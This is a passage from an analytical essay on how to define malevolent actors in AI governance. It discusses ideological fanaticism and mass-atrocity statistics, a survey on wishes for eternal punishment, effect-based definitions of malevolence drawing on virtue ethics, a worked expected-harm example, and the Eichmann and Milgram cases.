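| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| **By type of government** | | |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
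| Democracies | not given | under 3% |

The figures for motive leave out about 39 million deaths, presumably because the motives were mixed or unclear. Regimes that were both fanatical and totalitarian caused 138 million deaths. Fanatics without a totalitarian state therefore caused another 36 million, which is the best reason in these figures for studying fanaticism separately from totalitarianism.

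Althaus and colleagues did the classification themselves, and they acknowledge that they aren't historians and are unsure about many of their decisions. Some of these decisions make little difference. Adjusting the death tolls for world population, for instance, would probably bring the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduce the fanatical entries from eight to seven. A more serious weakness is that they knew what they expected to find. The result would be more convincing if historians who had never heard the hypothesis had classified the same events.

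How famines are counted makes a bigger difference. Althaus and colleagues included the famine in Ukraine in the 1930s because the evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They excluded the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million, because they thought nobody had intended these deaths. Including them would raise the total to between 308 and 313 million. The fanatics' share would then fall from 69% to about 56% if none of these famines counted as fanatical, or to about 65% if Mao's did. Althaus thinks fanatical zeal clearly drove the Great Leap Forward, even though nobody meant to starve the peasants.

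The claim that fanatics were involved in most of the killing therefore holds either way, but the impression that democracies do very little harm is less certain. If nineteenth-century Britain counts as a democracy, which is debatable, the Indian famines alone would make up 8% to 10% of the enlarged total.

One reader complained that it is circular to count only intended deaths and then find that fanatics caused them. Althaus replied that people also kill on purpose for strategic advantage, resources or personal glory, as in two of the ten worst cases. He is right that the result could have been different. But a list of intended killings can't show whether fanatics do more harm than people who let others die through indifference, because it leaves out most of the indifferent people.

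Some independent evidence comes from *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, by the economist Mukesh Eswaran (2021). The paper assumes that groups commit atrocities to gain territory, and adds the effects of an "us and them" identity. In its data for 1800 to 2020, religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, and religion has a stronger effect than ethnicity. These results fit the view that ideology drives people to kill, but also the view that it makes ordinary wars over land bloodier.

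### How many people want eternal punishment

Some fanatics want harm for its own sake, because they think their enemies deserve it. Retributivism is the view that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. Most people seem to be retributivists to some extent, but they want to punish only a fairly small number of serious offenders, and only for a limited time, whereas a fanatic may want to punish many more people, and for ever.

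Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how common such wishes are. They kept the 1,084 whose answers seemed reliable. They dropped people who failed an attention check, admitted that they hadn't answered honestly or gave an impossible age. They also dropped people whose percentages were clearly inconsistent, such as someone who said that 80% of humanity deserved very happy lives and 60% deserved unbearable pain for ever.

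Respondents counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they met three conditions:

1. They agreed with a statement in favour of eternal punishment, for example that people should create hell if it doesn't exist.
2. They chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain.
3. They thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain for ever.

The table shows how many people met all three conditions, depending on which statement they had to agree with.

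| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there is no hell, we should create one for evil people | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that torments deserving people for ever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion can't be the whole explanation, since most people in China are atheists or agnostics.

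In Pakistan, 51% agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Some of the others who agreed may have wanted hell as a deterrent rather than wanting people to suffer. Others may have clicked through the survey to earn their fee, using each question to express disapproval of evil people.

Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents passed the reliability checks. If every country began with the same number of people, about 67 Pakistanis remained, and 10.5% of them is seven people. With a sample that small, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 5% and 20%. The survey is therefore poor evidence that one nation is more vindictive than another. The samples weren't representative either. Among the Americans, 39% of those recruited through one website were atheists or agnostics, compared with about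 14% of those recruited through another.

The wish to create hell had a correlation of 0.25 with sadism and slightly higher correlations, from 0.26 to 0.37, with several questions about fanaticism. The strongest correlation was with the view that society should always follow the respondent's own principles, even if other people disagree. These correlations are modest, which suggests that many people who want eternal punishment are not especially sadistic, so a test for sadism would miss them.

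Answering a survey is much easier than acting on the answer, so most of these people would probably never torture anyone. Althaus and colleagues reply that a powerful AI could make carrying out a wish almost as easy as answering a question, because the AI would ask what the user wanted and the user would only have to tell it.

### Intended harm and harm as a by-product

Hunger, disease and old age have killed far more people than fanatics have. Althaus and colleagues still concentrate on intended deaths because they think such deaths reveal what people want for its own sake, and they expect these preferences to matter more in future. Almost nobody wants famine or malaria, so people get rid of them when they have the means, and deaths from infection and starvation have fallen sharply since 1800. Agents with enormous control over the world could remove nearly all the suffering that nobody wants,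 so most of the suffering left would be suffering that somebody wanted.

A common reply is that most of the harm people do is a by-product of other aims, and that greater power could produce more of it. One reader was far more worried about people who would preserve wild nature for its beauty, along with the suffering of its animals. Althaus answered that such people don't want the animals to suffer. They might accept the same forests without the pain, especially if somebody else supplied the resources. But a fanatic who wants heretics to suffer can't accept a substitute that removes the suffering.

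This answer is sound but limited, because it depends on how much it costs to avoid the harm and who pays. A person who cares a little about the victims will choose a harmless method once it is cheap enough. The indifferent executive will sell the dangerous version of her product if the safe one costs even a cent more, unless someone else covers the difference.

Technology can also increase harmful side effects faster than it lowers the cost of avoiding them. Factory farmers don't want their chickens to suffer, but modern methods have let them keep far more chickens in bad conditions. Althaus and colleagues call factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time, though they leave it out of their figures.

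The argument about terminal preferences is therefore strongest for a distant future in which harmless methods require almost no resources. People mainly concerned with astronomical suffering in that future have reason to fear the zealot more than the executive. For the next few decades, the executive may be at least as dangerous.

### Could anyone change a fanatic's mind?

An AI might be able to correct a zealot who is simply wrong about who is evil. Some researchers have proposed that an AI should do what its user would want if he knew more and were more like the person he wished to be. This might be an improvement for most people, but Althaus and colleagues doubt that it would help with fanatics, many of whom wish to be more devout and unwavering rather than more open-minded.

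In one thought experiment, the leader of a theocratic state who has had thousands of people tortured and executed obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040. If he learned that his beliefs were false, he would also learn that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI trying to spare him this pain might change the world to fit his beliefs instead. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists wise enough to build an AI that served them faithfully might also be humble enough to let it consider everyone's values. But fanatics could steal the technology without becoming humble.

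On this view, fanatics may be harder to deal with than people with dark traits. Many people with dark traits know that they have them and wish they didn't. Most are also self-centred, so others may be able to stop them by offering them something they want. A fanatic is more likely to approve of his own most harmful wishes, and he may regard any compromise as a betrayal. His enemies also have more reason to believe his threats than his promises, since they know he thinks they deserve to suffer.

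This description probably fits leaders better than followers. Althaus and colleagues accept that followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, that some only conform or hope to advance their careers, and that many fanatics eventually reform.

### Liberal governments and plain conquerors

Some readers thought the category was too lenient on liberal societies. One, a sociologist, argued that confident worldviews that seem rational can be as dangerous as open zealotry, citing Indonesia in 1965–66, where anti-communists killed hundreds of thousands of people with American support. Althaus agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but he blamed fanatical anti-communism and argued that liberal democracies had failed to live up to their principles. Another reader pointed out that Marxists often defend communism in the same way.

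Althaus answered that liberal governments have to hide such crimes from their parliaments and voters, and that a free press, courts and elections can later expose them. He added that one-party rule and the suppression of class enemies are part of the Leninist plan. This is a reasonable argument about which system is safer, but it doesn't show where fanaticism will appear. If officials of a liberal democracy could be fanatical anti-communists, researchers should look for fanatics in liberal democracies as well as in dictatorships.

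Althaus thinks that colonialism and laissez-faire economics probably contributed substantially to the Indian famines. An official who refused to interfere with the grain trade while people starved may have been much too sure of his theory, but he didn't need to hate anyone or use violence. The triad therefore wouldn't identify him as a fanatic, even though his ideology probably contributed to millions of deaths.

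Conquerors kill on purpose without needing much of an ideology. One reader on LessWrong, a discussion site that also carries *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, argued that the Mongols wanted an empire and didn't consider their enemies evil. A reply cited historians who think Genghis Khan came to believe that heaven had given him the right to rule the world, and that he treated anyone who denied this as an enemy. The reader found this weak because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. The reader thought conquest had been constant throughout history and had only occasionally involved ideology.

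A conqueror who slaughters a city so that the next one will surrender has chosen harm as a means, so the wider intent-based definition covers him. But he needn't be a fanatic, and he might not have wanted anyone to suffer if the city had surrendered. The reply on LessWrong was that "pure conquerors" have no reason to torment anyone for ever and are more open to bargaining. That matters to people worried about s-risks, but such conquerors would still harm people in their way.

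The same reader accepted that ideology was to blame for Stalin's Great Purge, which was useless and self-destructive. This suggests a way to tell ideology from greed or ambition, which can explain an atrocity that brings its organisers land or money but are a much less plausible explanation for one that weakens them.

### Inside malevolence or beside it

Of the six actors, only the zealot is clearly a fanatic. The sadist may have no cause beyond his own pleasure. The indifferent executive and the proud racer have no sacred "us" and no evil enemy. The well-meaning leaker comes closer, since he acted on a strong moral conviction, but one leak doesn't show that he would ignore contrary evidence or use violence. As for the harmful organisation, Katsafanas argues that a group is fanatical only if something about it encourages fanaticism in its members. A knitting club whose members all happen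 to be neo-Nazis doesn't qualify if they only knit there, and neither does a company that only encourages its staff to meet targets.

Governance researchers could call fanatics malevolent too. This is convenient when the same safeguards work against both fanatics and the people already called malevolent, as protections against coups and the theft of AI models do. But studies of dark traits may not apply to selfless zealots, who might score low on a questionnaire about callousness. Buhler noticed this difficulty when he widened the term.

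The wider term would also cover ideological fanatics, whom Althaus and colleagues very roughly estimate at 500 million to a billion people, or 6% to 12% of the world's population. They base this mainly on surveys of support for ideological violence, and the estimate depends heavily on where they draw the line. Most of these people will presumably never kill anyone. Calling them all malevolent would insult many of them and give governments another word to use against religious and political opponents.

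Treating fanaticism as a separate danger alongside malevolence avoids this and lets researchers use the right evidence for each. They would still have to avoid counting the same victims twice, because Hitler, Stalin and Mao are the main examples of both dangers. A candidate without dark traits could also still be a fanatic. To find out, an institution would have to ask what the candidate believes and what he would do to people who disagree, and in a free society there are good reasons to be wary of such questions.

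On balance, people who do harm because they think it right should be kept separate from malevolent people, but the two groups overlap. A zealot who thinks his enemies deserve to suffer is malevolent even under the strict intent-based definition. His prisoners would be no better off than a sadist's, though he may sincerely call their suffering justice.

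## Malevolence defined by its usual effects

Under an effect-based definition, a trait or preference is malevolent if it regularly raises expected harm in the setting where people act on it, whatever their motives. A person is malevolent if they have such a trait or preference to a marked degree. People who work to prevent catastrophes may decide that motives are irrelevant, just as a prisoner under torture gains nothing from learning that his torturer means well.

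Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people counts the same as the certainty of killing ten. The word "regularly" excludes flukes, so generosity is not malevolent just because a man gives a stranger his train ticket and the train crashes.

### What the definition leaves open

In *Consequentialism and Virtue*, Hartman and Bronson list twelve questions that anyone who defines virtue by its consequences must answer. Most of the same questions apply to defining malevolence by its effects, and the answers can change who counts as malevolent.

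A trait can only raise harm compared with something else. Suppose a developer tests each new AI system for a month. Her habit lowers expected harm compared with a rival who tests for a week, but raises it compared with one who tests for a year. A board choosing between two candidates would naturally compare them with each other, while a researcher might compare someone with the average person in the same job.

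The setting matters because a trait that saves lives in one place can get people killed in another. Stubbornness is useful in a safety inspector whose employer is pressing her to sign a form, but dangerous in a pilot who won't turn back from a storm. How narrowly one describes the setting also matters. A developer's impatience might do little harm in AI companies generally but a great deal in those whose closest rival is about to release a product.

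Whether a trait counts as malevolent can also depend on the period over which its effects are counted. An impatient developer might make a cancer drug available five years sooner but lose control of her AI system in the tenth year. Someone who counted only the effects of the first five years would conclude that her impatience saved lives.

Which traits count as malevolent also depends on how researchers measure harm. If they count only deaths, a tyrant who keeps everybody alive in misery does no harm. They must choose between total and average harm as well. Impatience is much more common than sadism, so it may do more harm in total, even if the average sadist in power does far more than the average impatient person. Hartman and Bronson discuss a similar problem with virtues. If wit did more good than justice only because people had more occasions to be witty, it would be strange to call wit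 the better virtue. They therefore prefer averages, though they admit that a trait exercised only once, with spectacular results, could get a misleadingly high average.

That exception is a problem for AI governance because nobody has yet used an AGI to destroy or rule the world, so researchers can't observe what a trait "regularly" does in such cases. They have to estimate it from smaller harms, and the estimate may be badly wrong.

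### Driver and Bradley on good and bad character

Aristotle thought that virtue requires practical wisdom, so nobody could be virtuous out of ignorance. Driver (2001), in *Uneasy Virtue*, rejects this. She thinks that a modest person underestimates her own merits, and that modesty is still a virtue. She also cites Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery out of sympathy while believing that he is doing wrong. On Driver's account, a virtue is a character trait that systematically produces more good than harm in the actual world, so good intentions matter only because they usually lead to good results.

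The effect-based definition of malevolence is roughly the reverse of Driver's definition of virtue. Under this definition, ill will usually counts as malevolent because people who wish others harm usually cause some. But a trait that involves no ill will also counts if its results are as bad.

Driver accepts that a trait can stop being a virtue when circumstances change. Her example is chastity, which she thinks was a virtue when unchaste women faced disastrous consequences, and stopped being one once birth control and paternity tests made those consequences avoidable. The idea is useful to people who study new technologies. For example, a developer's pride may only annoy her colleagues if she works on accounting software, but could be deadly if she works on AGI.

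In *Virtue Consequentialism*, Bradley (2005) objects that Driver's account makes character depend too much on luck. He imagines a man called Lucky, the only malicious person in his world. Lucky sneezes whenever he tries to insult someone, birds block his bullets, and everyone takes his online abuse as irony. His malice never hurts anyone, so it isn't a vice on Driver's account, although it obviously seems to be one. Bradley's solution is to count what a trait would do in circumstances that haven't come about. Hartman and Bronson agree, but count only circumstances that could easily have arisen.

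Driver limits her account to the actual world because she thinks moral judgments serve a practical purpose and imaginary circumstances have little practical importance. But such circumstances matter to someone trying to prevent a catastrophe. Most sadists never get access to a powerful AI system, so their sadism has had no actual effect on humanity's future. Under a definition based on actual effects, none of them would count as malevolent until one had caused a catastrophe. A definition based on expected harm avoids this problem because it includes harms that might happen, although someone still has to judge how likely they are.

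Bradley later added the case of Horribleland, where earthquakes, volcanoes and monsters cause almost constant suffering. Even the kindest person there can only make things slightly less bad. If a virtue must produce more good than harm, Horribleland has no virtuous people, and even those who spend their lives helping others are vicious. Bradley thinks that calling a trait a virtue implicitly compares it with some other trait. On this view, compassion is a virtue in Horribleland because it has better effects than cruelty or indifference.

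Hartman and Bronson reply that Driver can count preventing suffering as a good result, so compassion may pass her test. They may be right about Driver, but Bradley's comparison is still the better model for malevolence. A leader whose country is in an arms race may have only dangerous options. If she picks the least dangerous one, the expected harm is still high, but it would be absurd to call her malevolent.

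### Card: blame without malice

Neither Driver's account nor the effect-based definition requires that anyone be to blame. Claudia Card's theory of evil, by contrast, drops malice but keeps blame. According to a review of *The Atrocity Paradigm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her 2002 book defines an evil as a harm that meets three conditions:

1. Someone could reasonably have foreseen it.
2. Someone culpably inflicted it, or culpably tolerated it, made it worse or kept it going.
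3. It deprives other people of the basics of a tolerable life or a decent death, or seriously risks doing so.

One of Card's examples is the Tuskegee syphilis experiments, in which American government doctors left black men untreated to study the disease. The doctors wanted data and did not aim to make the men suffer. Card explained in a University of Wisconsin–Madison news story (2001) that wrongdoing can be negligent, reckless or callous, and that the harm distinguishes evil from ordinary wrongdoing.

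The indifferent executive does evil on this account if her product injures people badly enough, since she has read the warnings and has no good excuse. The proud racer probably does too if her untested system causes a catastrophe, because beating a rival is no excuse for risking one. The well-meaning leaker is a harder case because he makes it possible for other people to do terrible things. Calder (2022), in *Evil and Feminist Ethics*, argues that Card's theory fails to draw the distinction she intended between evil actions and complicity in evil deeds, so some acts that seem merely wrong count as evil.

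Card judges deeds and doesn't divide people into good and evil, so her theory can't identify malevolent actors by itself. Someone could adapt it by calling actors malevolent if they are unusually likely to do evil in her sense, but that definition would have the same difficulties as her theory.

In her 2010 book *Confronting Evils*, Card replaced "culpable" with "inexcusable" in her definition of evil. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks what could ever excuse a harm that nobody should have to suffer. Card considers a choice between enslaving prisoners of war and killing them, and thinks someone who chooses slavery as the lesser horror may be excusably tolerating an evil. The reviewer asks how the slavery can still be an evil if there is a good excuse for it, since Card's definition requires that there be none.

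The reviewer also doubts that people can always recognise an intolerable harm before they know its causes. His example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which one historian blamed on Winston Churchill's contempt for Indians and another writer blamed on several wartime disasters that happened at once. The victims starved in either case, but only the first explanation makes the famine indisputably evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that Card's theory still relies on motives, because her evildoers must want something that doesn't justify the harm they could foresee.

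A definition of malevolence that supports blame probably has to consider more than effects, because blaming someone fairly requires knowing what they could foresee and why they went ahead. A definition based only on effects avoids those questions, but it gives no grounds for blaming the people it identifies.

### Risk-conducive preferences

The October 2023 essay that called a desperate government "malevolent" used a form of the effect-based definition. It identified risk-conducive preferences, those whose fulfilment would make a catastrophe more likely, and sorted them by how directly they would raise that risk.

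| Order | If someone fulfilled the preference | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The result would itself be an existential catastrophe | Human extinction; one set of values imposed for ever; a collapse from which civilisation can't recover |
| 1 | A catastrophe would become much more likely | A far smaller human population; large-scale conflict; the removal of civilisation |
| 2+ | A catastrophe would become more likely, but less directly | Winning a war or an election; less crime; higher profits |

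The order doesn't depend on the reason for the preference. The essay lists preventing suffering among the reasons someone might want humanity to die out. A person with this reason could be exceptionally compassionate and still have a preference of order 0. At the other end of the scale, the wish to reduce crime qualifies because a government taking it to extremes might monitor and control everyone, and so lock in its own values. The essay describes this wish as less risky than a desire to return to hunting and gathering, which could leave humanity too weak to survive or rebuild.

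The scheme classifies preferences by what would happen if people got what they wanted, but much of the harm people do comes from how they pursue it. Of the six actors, the proud racer wants to be first with a system that does people good. Nobody would be hurt if she got exactly that, and the danger comes from the tests she skips, so her preference is of order 2+ at most. The sadist wants his prisoners to suffer, which is horrible but may not threaten humanity's future unless he wants the same for everyone. Oddly, both could therefore rank below an eccentric who hopes for human extinction but does nothing about it.

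The essay partly corrects for this by judging how dangerous an actor is on two further factors. One is willingness to act, especially by extreme methods such as hurting people or damaging property. The other is resources, including money, talent and parts of AI systems. Resources can change fastest, so a list of dangerous actors that included only rich ones would soon be out of date. A small extremist group might find a billionaire backer or steal a powerful model overnight, and progress in computing keeps lowering the cost of building one.

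These two factors seem more useful than the orders. In a comment under the essay, one of the researchers said the section on risk-conducive preferences wasn't important enough to justify its length.

### From threat to expected harm

Defence analysts have long used a similar idea, that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Singer was writing about disarmament in the Cold War, and he concluded that countries should transfer their weapons to United Nations custody. Because the formula is a product, the perceived threat is zero if either factor is zero, as with an enemy that has no weapons or a friend that has many.

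Singer's "capability" corresponds to the essay's "resources". His "intent" covers both preferences and willingness to act, which the essay sensibly separates, since many people with extreme views never act on them. Singer's formula also measures how threatening a country looks, which may differ from how threatening it is, because a hostile government can hide its intentions and a peaceful one can seem hostile to a nervous neighbour.

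For AI, the formula has a more serious limitation. The proud racer doesn't intend to hurt anyone, so her intent is zero and she poses no threat at all. An effect-based definition needs a formula that includes accidents:

Expected harm = chance of influence × chance of a harmful act × severity

Here "influence" means decisive control over a powerful AI system. The chance of a harmful act is the chance that someone with that control will do something disastrous, whether from cruelty, carelessness or pride.

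The following numbers are invented. A severity of 100 stands for human extinction, and the sadist gets 300 because he might keep people alive in order to hurt them. The table compares him with the proud racer, first where nobody can stop developers from releasing whatever they like, and then where every developer needs an outside body's approval.

| Setting and actor | Chance of influence | Chance of a harmful act | Severity | Expected harm |
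|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked race: proud racer | 0.2 | 0.05 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Unchecked race: sadist | 0.01 | 0.3 | 300 | 0.9 |
| Approval required: proud racer | 0.2 | 0.005 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Approval required: sadist | 0.01 | 0.1 | 300 | 0.3 |

In the unchecked race, the proud racer is slightly more dangerous than the sadist. She is far less likely to do something terrible with a powerful system, but 20 times as likely to have one. Once they need approval from an outside body, her chance of a harmful act falls by nine-tenths, because the body notices that she has skipped the tests. The sadist looks for ways around the rule, so his chance falls by only two-thirds, making him three times as dangerous as she is.

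The new rule has not changed the racer's pride or the sadist's cruelty. But if the threshold for malevolence were an expected harm of 0.2, the rule would have stopped the racer from being malevolent without her knowing anything about it. People don't normally think that a law about software can improve someone's character.

The calculation is more sensible as a guide to policy. The approval rule cuts the two actors' combined expected harm from 1.9 to 0.4, and most of the benefit comes from restraining the racer. A government that considered only sadists would underestimate the rule's benefit.

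### How far to trust such numbers

A small change in one estimate would reverse the ranking in the unchecked race. With the other numbers fixed, the sadist's expected harm is three times his chance of a harmful act, so it exceeds the racer's if that chance is just over one in three instead of 0.3. Nobody could estimate a tyrant's future behaviour that precisely. The ranking under the approval rule is less sensitive, since the sadist's chance of a harmful act would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.03 before the racer's expected harm exceeded his.

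Multiplying separate estimates can also mislead. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticises a similar formula, which American officials used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. One problem is that such formulas leave out correlations between their terms, and accounting for these can reverse a ranking.

Suppose that calm and chaotic times are equally likely. In calm times, the sadist has a 0.002 chance of gaining influence and a 0.1 chance of using it harmfully. In chaotic times, these chances rise to 0.018 and 0.5. His expected harm is then 0.06 in calm times and 2.7 in chaotic ones, which averages 1.38, well above the racer's. Multiplying the average chances in the table, 0.01 and 0.3, by 300 gives only 0.9, because it ignores the fact that he is most likely to gain influence when he is most likely to abuse it. An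 analyst should therefore estimate how he would behave in the circumstances that would bring him to power, rather than in general.

The table also measures how much harm each actor might do, while the definition concerns how much harm a trait adds. These amounts can differ. Suppose an ordinary developer in the racer's place would feel nearly the same pressure to skip tests and have a 0.04 chance of a harmful act. Her expected harm would be 0.8, so the racer's pride adds 0.2. Suppose also that an ordinary ruler in the sadist's place would have a 0.1 chance of a harmful act with a severity of 100. His expected harm would be 0.1, so the sadism adds 0.8. By this measure, sadism is four times as harmful as pride, even in the unchecked race.

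Both measures are useful. The total is relevant to deciding where to put safeguards, because extinction is just as bad if an ordinary developer would have caused it too. When the decision is whether to replace a leader, the relevant measure is how much her traits add to the danger. In this example, replacing the racer would achieve little, because most of the danger comes from the race.

### The executive, the zealot and the leaker

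Under this definition, whether the indifferent executive counts as malevolent depends heavily on the law. She does if injuring customers costs her company little, because her indifference then regularly leads to injuries. If each injury would cost the company a lot, however, she might be safer than a kind but disorganised rival, since she watches costs closely.

Fines would have less effect on the zealot, who may accept them for the sake of his cause. He is malevolent in almost any setting that gives him power, although he might do little harm in a country where his side had already won peacefully and nobody opposed it.

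The leaker's belief that no company should hold so much power could lead to good results while AI models are weak, because a leak would let more people use and study them. The same belief could be disastrous once a model can help its users kill millions, and he might not notice when models reach that point. The harmful organisation could also count as malevolent if the definition applies to groups, though its harm may not come from any individual's traits or preferences.

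### Ordinary wishes, incompetence and luck

Under the essay's scheme, nearly every politician and business owner has some risk-conducive preference, because wanting to win elections or make a profit counts as one. A term that applies so widely can't help a laboratory decide whom to trust with its model. Hartman and Bronson make a related complaint about Driver, whose account seems to make almost every character trait either a virtue or a vice.

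A defender can reply that danger comes in degrees. The essay's example is an "overly strong" preference to win elections, with manipulation and social control as the means. A politician who wants to win but would accept defeat scores low, and one who would rig the count scores higher. This is a good reply for ranking risks, but a yes-or-no decision requires someone to choose a threshold. A low threshold would include many ordinary people, and a high one might miss the start of a dictatorship.

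Incompetence is a harder case for this definition. A well-meaning engineer who regularly makes serious mistakes raises expected harm as surely as a callous one. A defender of the definition could exclude her by saying that incompetence isn't a character trait, but would need to explain why that matters. Driver restricts virtue to psychological traits on the ground that only creatures with minds and characters can have virtues. Hartman and Bronson find this insufficient because, on a theory based only on consequences, hair colour could just as well be a virtue if it did enough good. Similarly, someone who says that only effects matter has no obvious reason to treat carelessness as malevolent and poor eyesight as a disability. To distinguish the two, they would have to reintroduce something about the person's will or responsibility.

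For safety purposes, it may be right for a definition based on effects to include incompetence. A laboratory should keep both callous and clumsy engineers away from a dangerous system. But it still needs to tell them apart, because retraining could help a clumsy engineer but probably not a callous one.

Bad luck is a smaller difficulty, since the word "regularly" excludes isolated accidents, but it doesn't exclude the bad luck of being in a bad setting. Hartman and Bronson mention the objection that, on Driver's view, a person can become better or worse by travelling somewhere else. Under this definition, a trusting researcher could likewise become malevolent by moving from a well-guarded laboratory to one full of spies, though the move is hardly a reason to think less of her.

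The definition can also leave out people who are cruel. Suppose a cruel general's reputation frightens his neighbours so much that nobody starts a war that would have killed far more people than he does. His cruelty lowers expected harm, so under this definition it isn't malevolent in that setting. Most people would still call him malevolent because of what he wants. Relying on his good effects would also be unwise, since they might end with the threat of war while his cruelty continued.

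### Whether to call it "malevolence"

The 2023 essay doesn't use "malevolent" consistently. After explaining that the word doesn't imply a wish to do evil, it describes people who might release a model openly as a group "without any malevolent intentions", in contrast to the malevolent actors who might download it. This is the everyday sense of the word. If two people who had just redefined the word went back to its everyday sense within a few pages, their readers will probably do the same.

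Evidence about what people mean by "virtue" gives the wide sense more support. Hartman and Bronson report 2013 studies by Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely in which people without philosophical training judged whether a trait was a virtue more by its good results than by the motives behind it. They might judge vices the same way. But unlike "virtue" and "vice", "malevolent" refers to the will, so these studies don't show that people would call a proud or clumsy person malevolent.

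Card argued that people shouldn't abandon a moral word just because politicians might abuse it, because they would then have to give up "right" and "wrong" as well. This is a fair defence of "evil", but not of the wide sense of "malevolent", which misleads people even when a writer uses it honestly and as defined.

The wide sense also makes some claims empty. If "malevolent" means "likely to cause harm", then the claim that malevolent people are dangerous is true by definition, and no study could support or refute it. Under an intent-based or trait-based definition, the same claim could be false, so it is worth investigating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to the concept of "evil", which some philosophers want to abandon because they think it explains nothing.

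A writer can also argue from one sense and draw a conclusion in the other. Suppose proud, careless and ambitious people cause 90% of the expected harm from powerful AI, and people who wish others harm cause 10%. In the wide sense, malevolent actors cause all of it. A reader might infer that a good test for sadism would prevent most of the harm, when it could prevent at most 10%. This is the motte-and-bailey fallacy that Buhler warned about when he widened the term.

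Diao argues against replacing "malevolent" with a more neutral term such as "dangerous", even though doing so would avoid many of these problems. Diao thinks the word's literal meaning, having ill will, accurately describes spite, callousness and sadism, and that the listener adds the condemnation. Diao also doubts that a new word would stay neutral. "Psychopath" comes from a German term meaning "suffering soul", and it became an insult because of the people it described.

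This is a reasonable defence of the word for people with ill will, though it fits callousness less well than spite or sadism. It doesn't justify the wide sense, which includes people who wish nobody ill. Diao's history of "psychopath" even supports using a different word for that sense. If a word takes on the reputation of whatever it describes, a word for people who are likely to cause harm will come to suggest danger, as it should.

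"Dangerous" isn't entirely neutral either, and a person called dangerous may still feel insulted. But the word doesn't misstate what he wants. It also fits a definition based on usual effects, because people understand that danger can depend on conditions, as when a road is dangerous in icy weather but safe in June.

Effects can still help researchers choose which traits to study, even if they don't define malevolence. Diao's essay starts with the question of which tendencies lead to very bad outcomes, and arrives at a set of traits centred on willingness to harm others. Researchers who start from outcomes can discover that a trait they feared is fairly harmless, or that one they admired, such as refusing to lose, is deadly in a race.

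## Harm without a malevolent person

Replacing a proud developer who skips safety tests does little good if competition would push almost anyone in her job to skip them too. On a structural account, most large-scale harm comes from pressures like this, and searching for malevolent individuals misses the main cause.

The account claims that the people who do the harm are mostly ordinary and that putting others in their places would change little. Either claim could be true without the other. A death squad may consist entirely of sadists, yet replacing them would change little if many others were willing to join. An ordinary official may be the only person who could have stopped a disaster, in which case a different official might have prevented it.

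### Eichmann in Jerusalem and in Buenos Aires

The best-known argument that ordinary people do terrible things concerns Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the transport of millions of Jews to their deaths. The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on his 1961 trial in Jerusalem. Her phrase "the banality of evil" comes from *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), where she described a diligent, ambitious official who spoke in clichés. She was more interested in his failure to think about what he was doing than in his obedience, though many readers have taken the phrase to mean that he only followed orders. She agreed with the court that he should hang.

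The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth later studied the records of Eichmann's years in hiding in Argentina. They include transcripts of long conversations in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Among sympathisers, Eichmann presented himself as an idealist and regretted that the Nazis hadn't killed more Jews. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), Stangneth concluded that he was a committed Nazi who played the dull clerk at his trial to save his life.

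Eichmann had a reason to misrepresent himself in both cities: he wanted to impress his friends in one and escape execution in the other. His actions during the war are better evidence. The psychologists Haslam and Reicher (2012) point out in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* that his orders were often vague, and he had to work out the practical details of the genocide himself. He also defied his superior Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, when he thought Himmler wasn't committed enough to extermination. A man who only wanted to please his superiors would hardly have done that.

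Eichmann therefore looks more like a zealot than a thoughtless clerk. This weakens Arendt's example more than it weakens the structural account, because the deportations depended on thousands of railway workers, typists and policemen, not all of whom shared his zeal.

### Milgram's volunteers and Zimbardo's guards

Two famous experiments seemed to show that almost anyone would behave as Arendt thought Eichmann had. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public, mostly men, for what he called a study of memory. The volunteers gave an actor fake electric shocks that they believed were real. The shocks started at 15 volts and rose by 15 volts with each mistake, up to 450. In the best-known version, all 40 volunteers went to at least 300 volts, and 26 (65%) went to 450. Milgram thought people facing an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see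 themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible.

The 65% figure is less typical than its fame suggests. According to *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Milgram ran 24 conditions, and a clear majority of participants gave every shock in only some of them. The proportion who did so ranged from none to nearly all, and across the conditions most people stopped early. The proportion fell to 48% when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale University to commercial premises, and to 20% when the man giving the instructions had no academic position.

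These differences partly support the structural account, since the setting had a large effect on similar groups of volunteers, but they don't fit the idea that people obey automatically. Haslam and Reicher think the volunteers continued because they identified with the scientific project and believed they were doing something worthwhile. Volunteers tended to continue when the experimenter told them the experiment required it, and typically refused when he said they had no choice. If they had simply been obedient, the direct order should have worked better.

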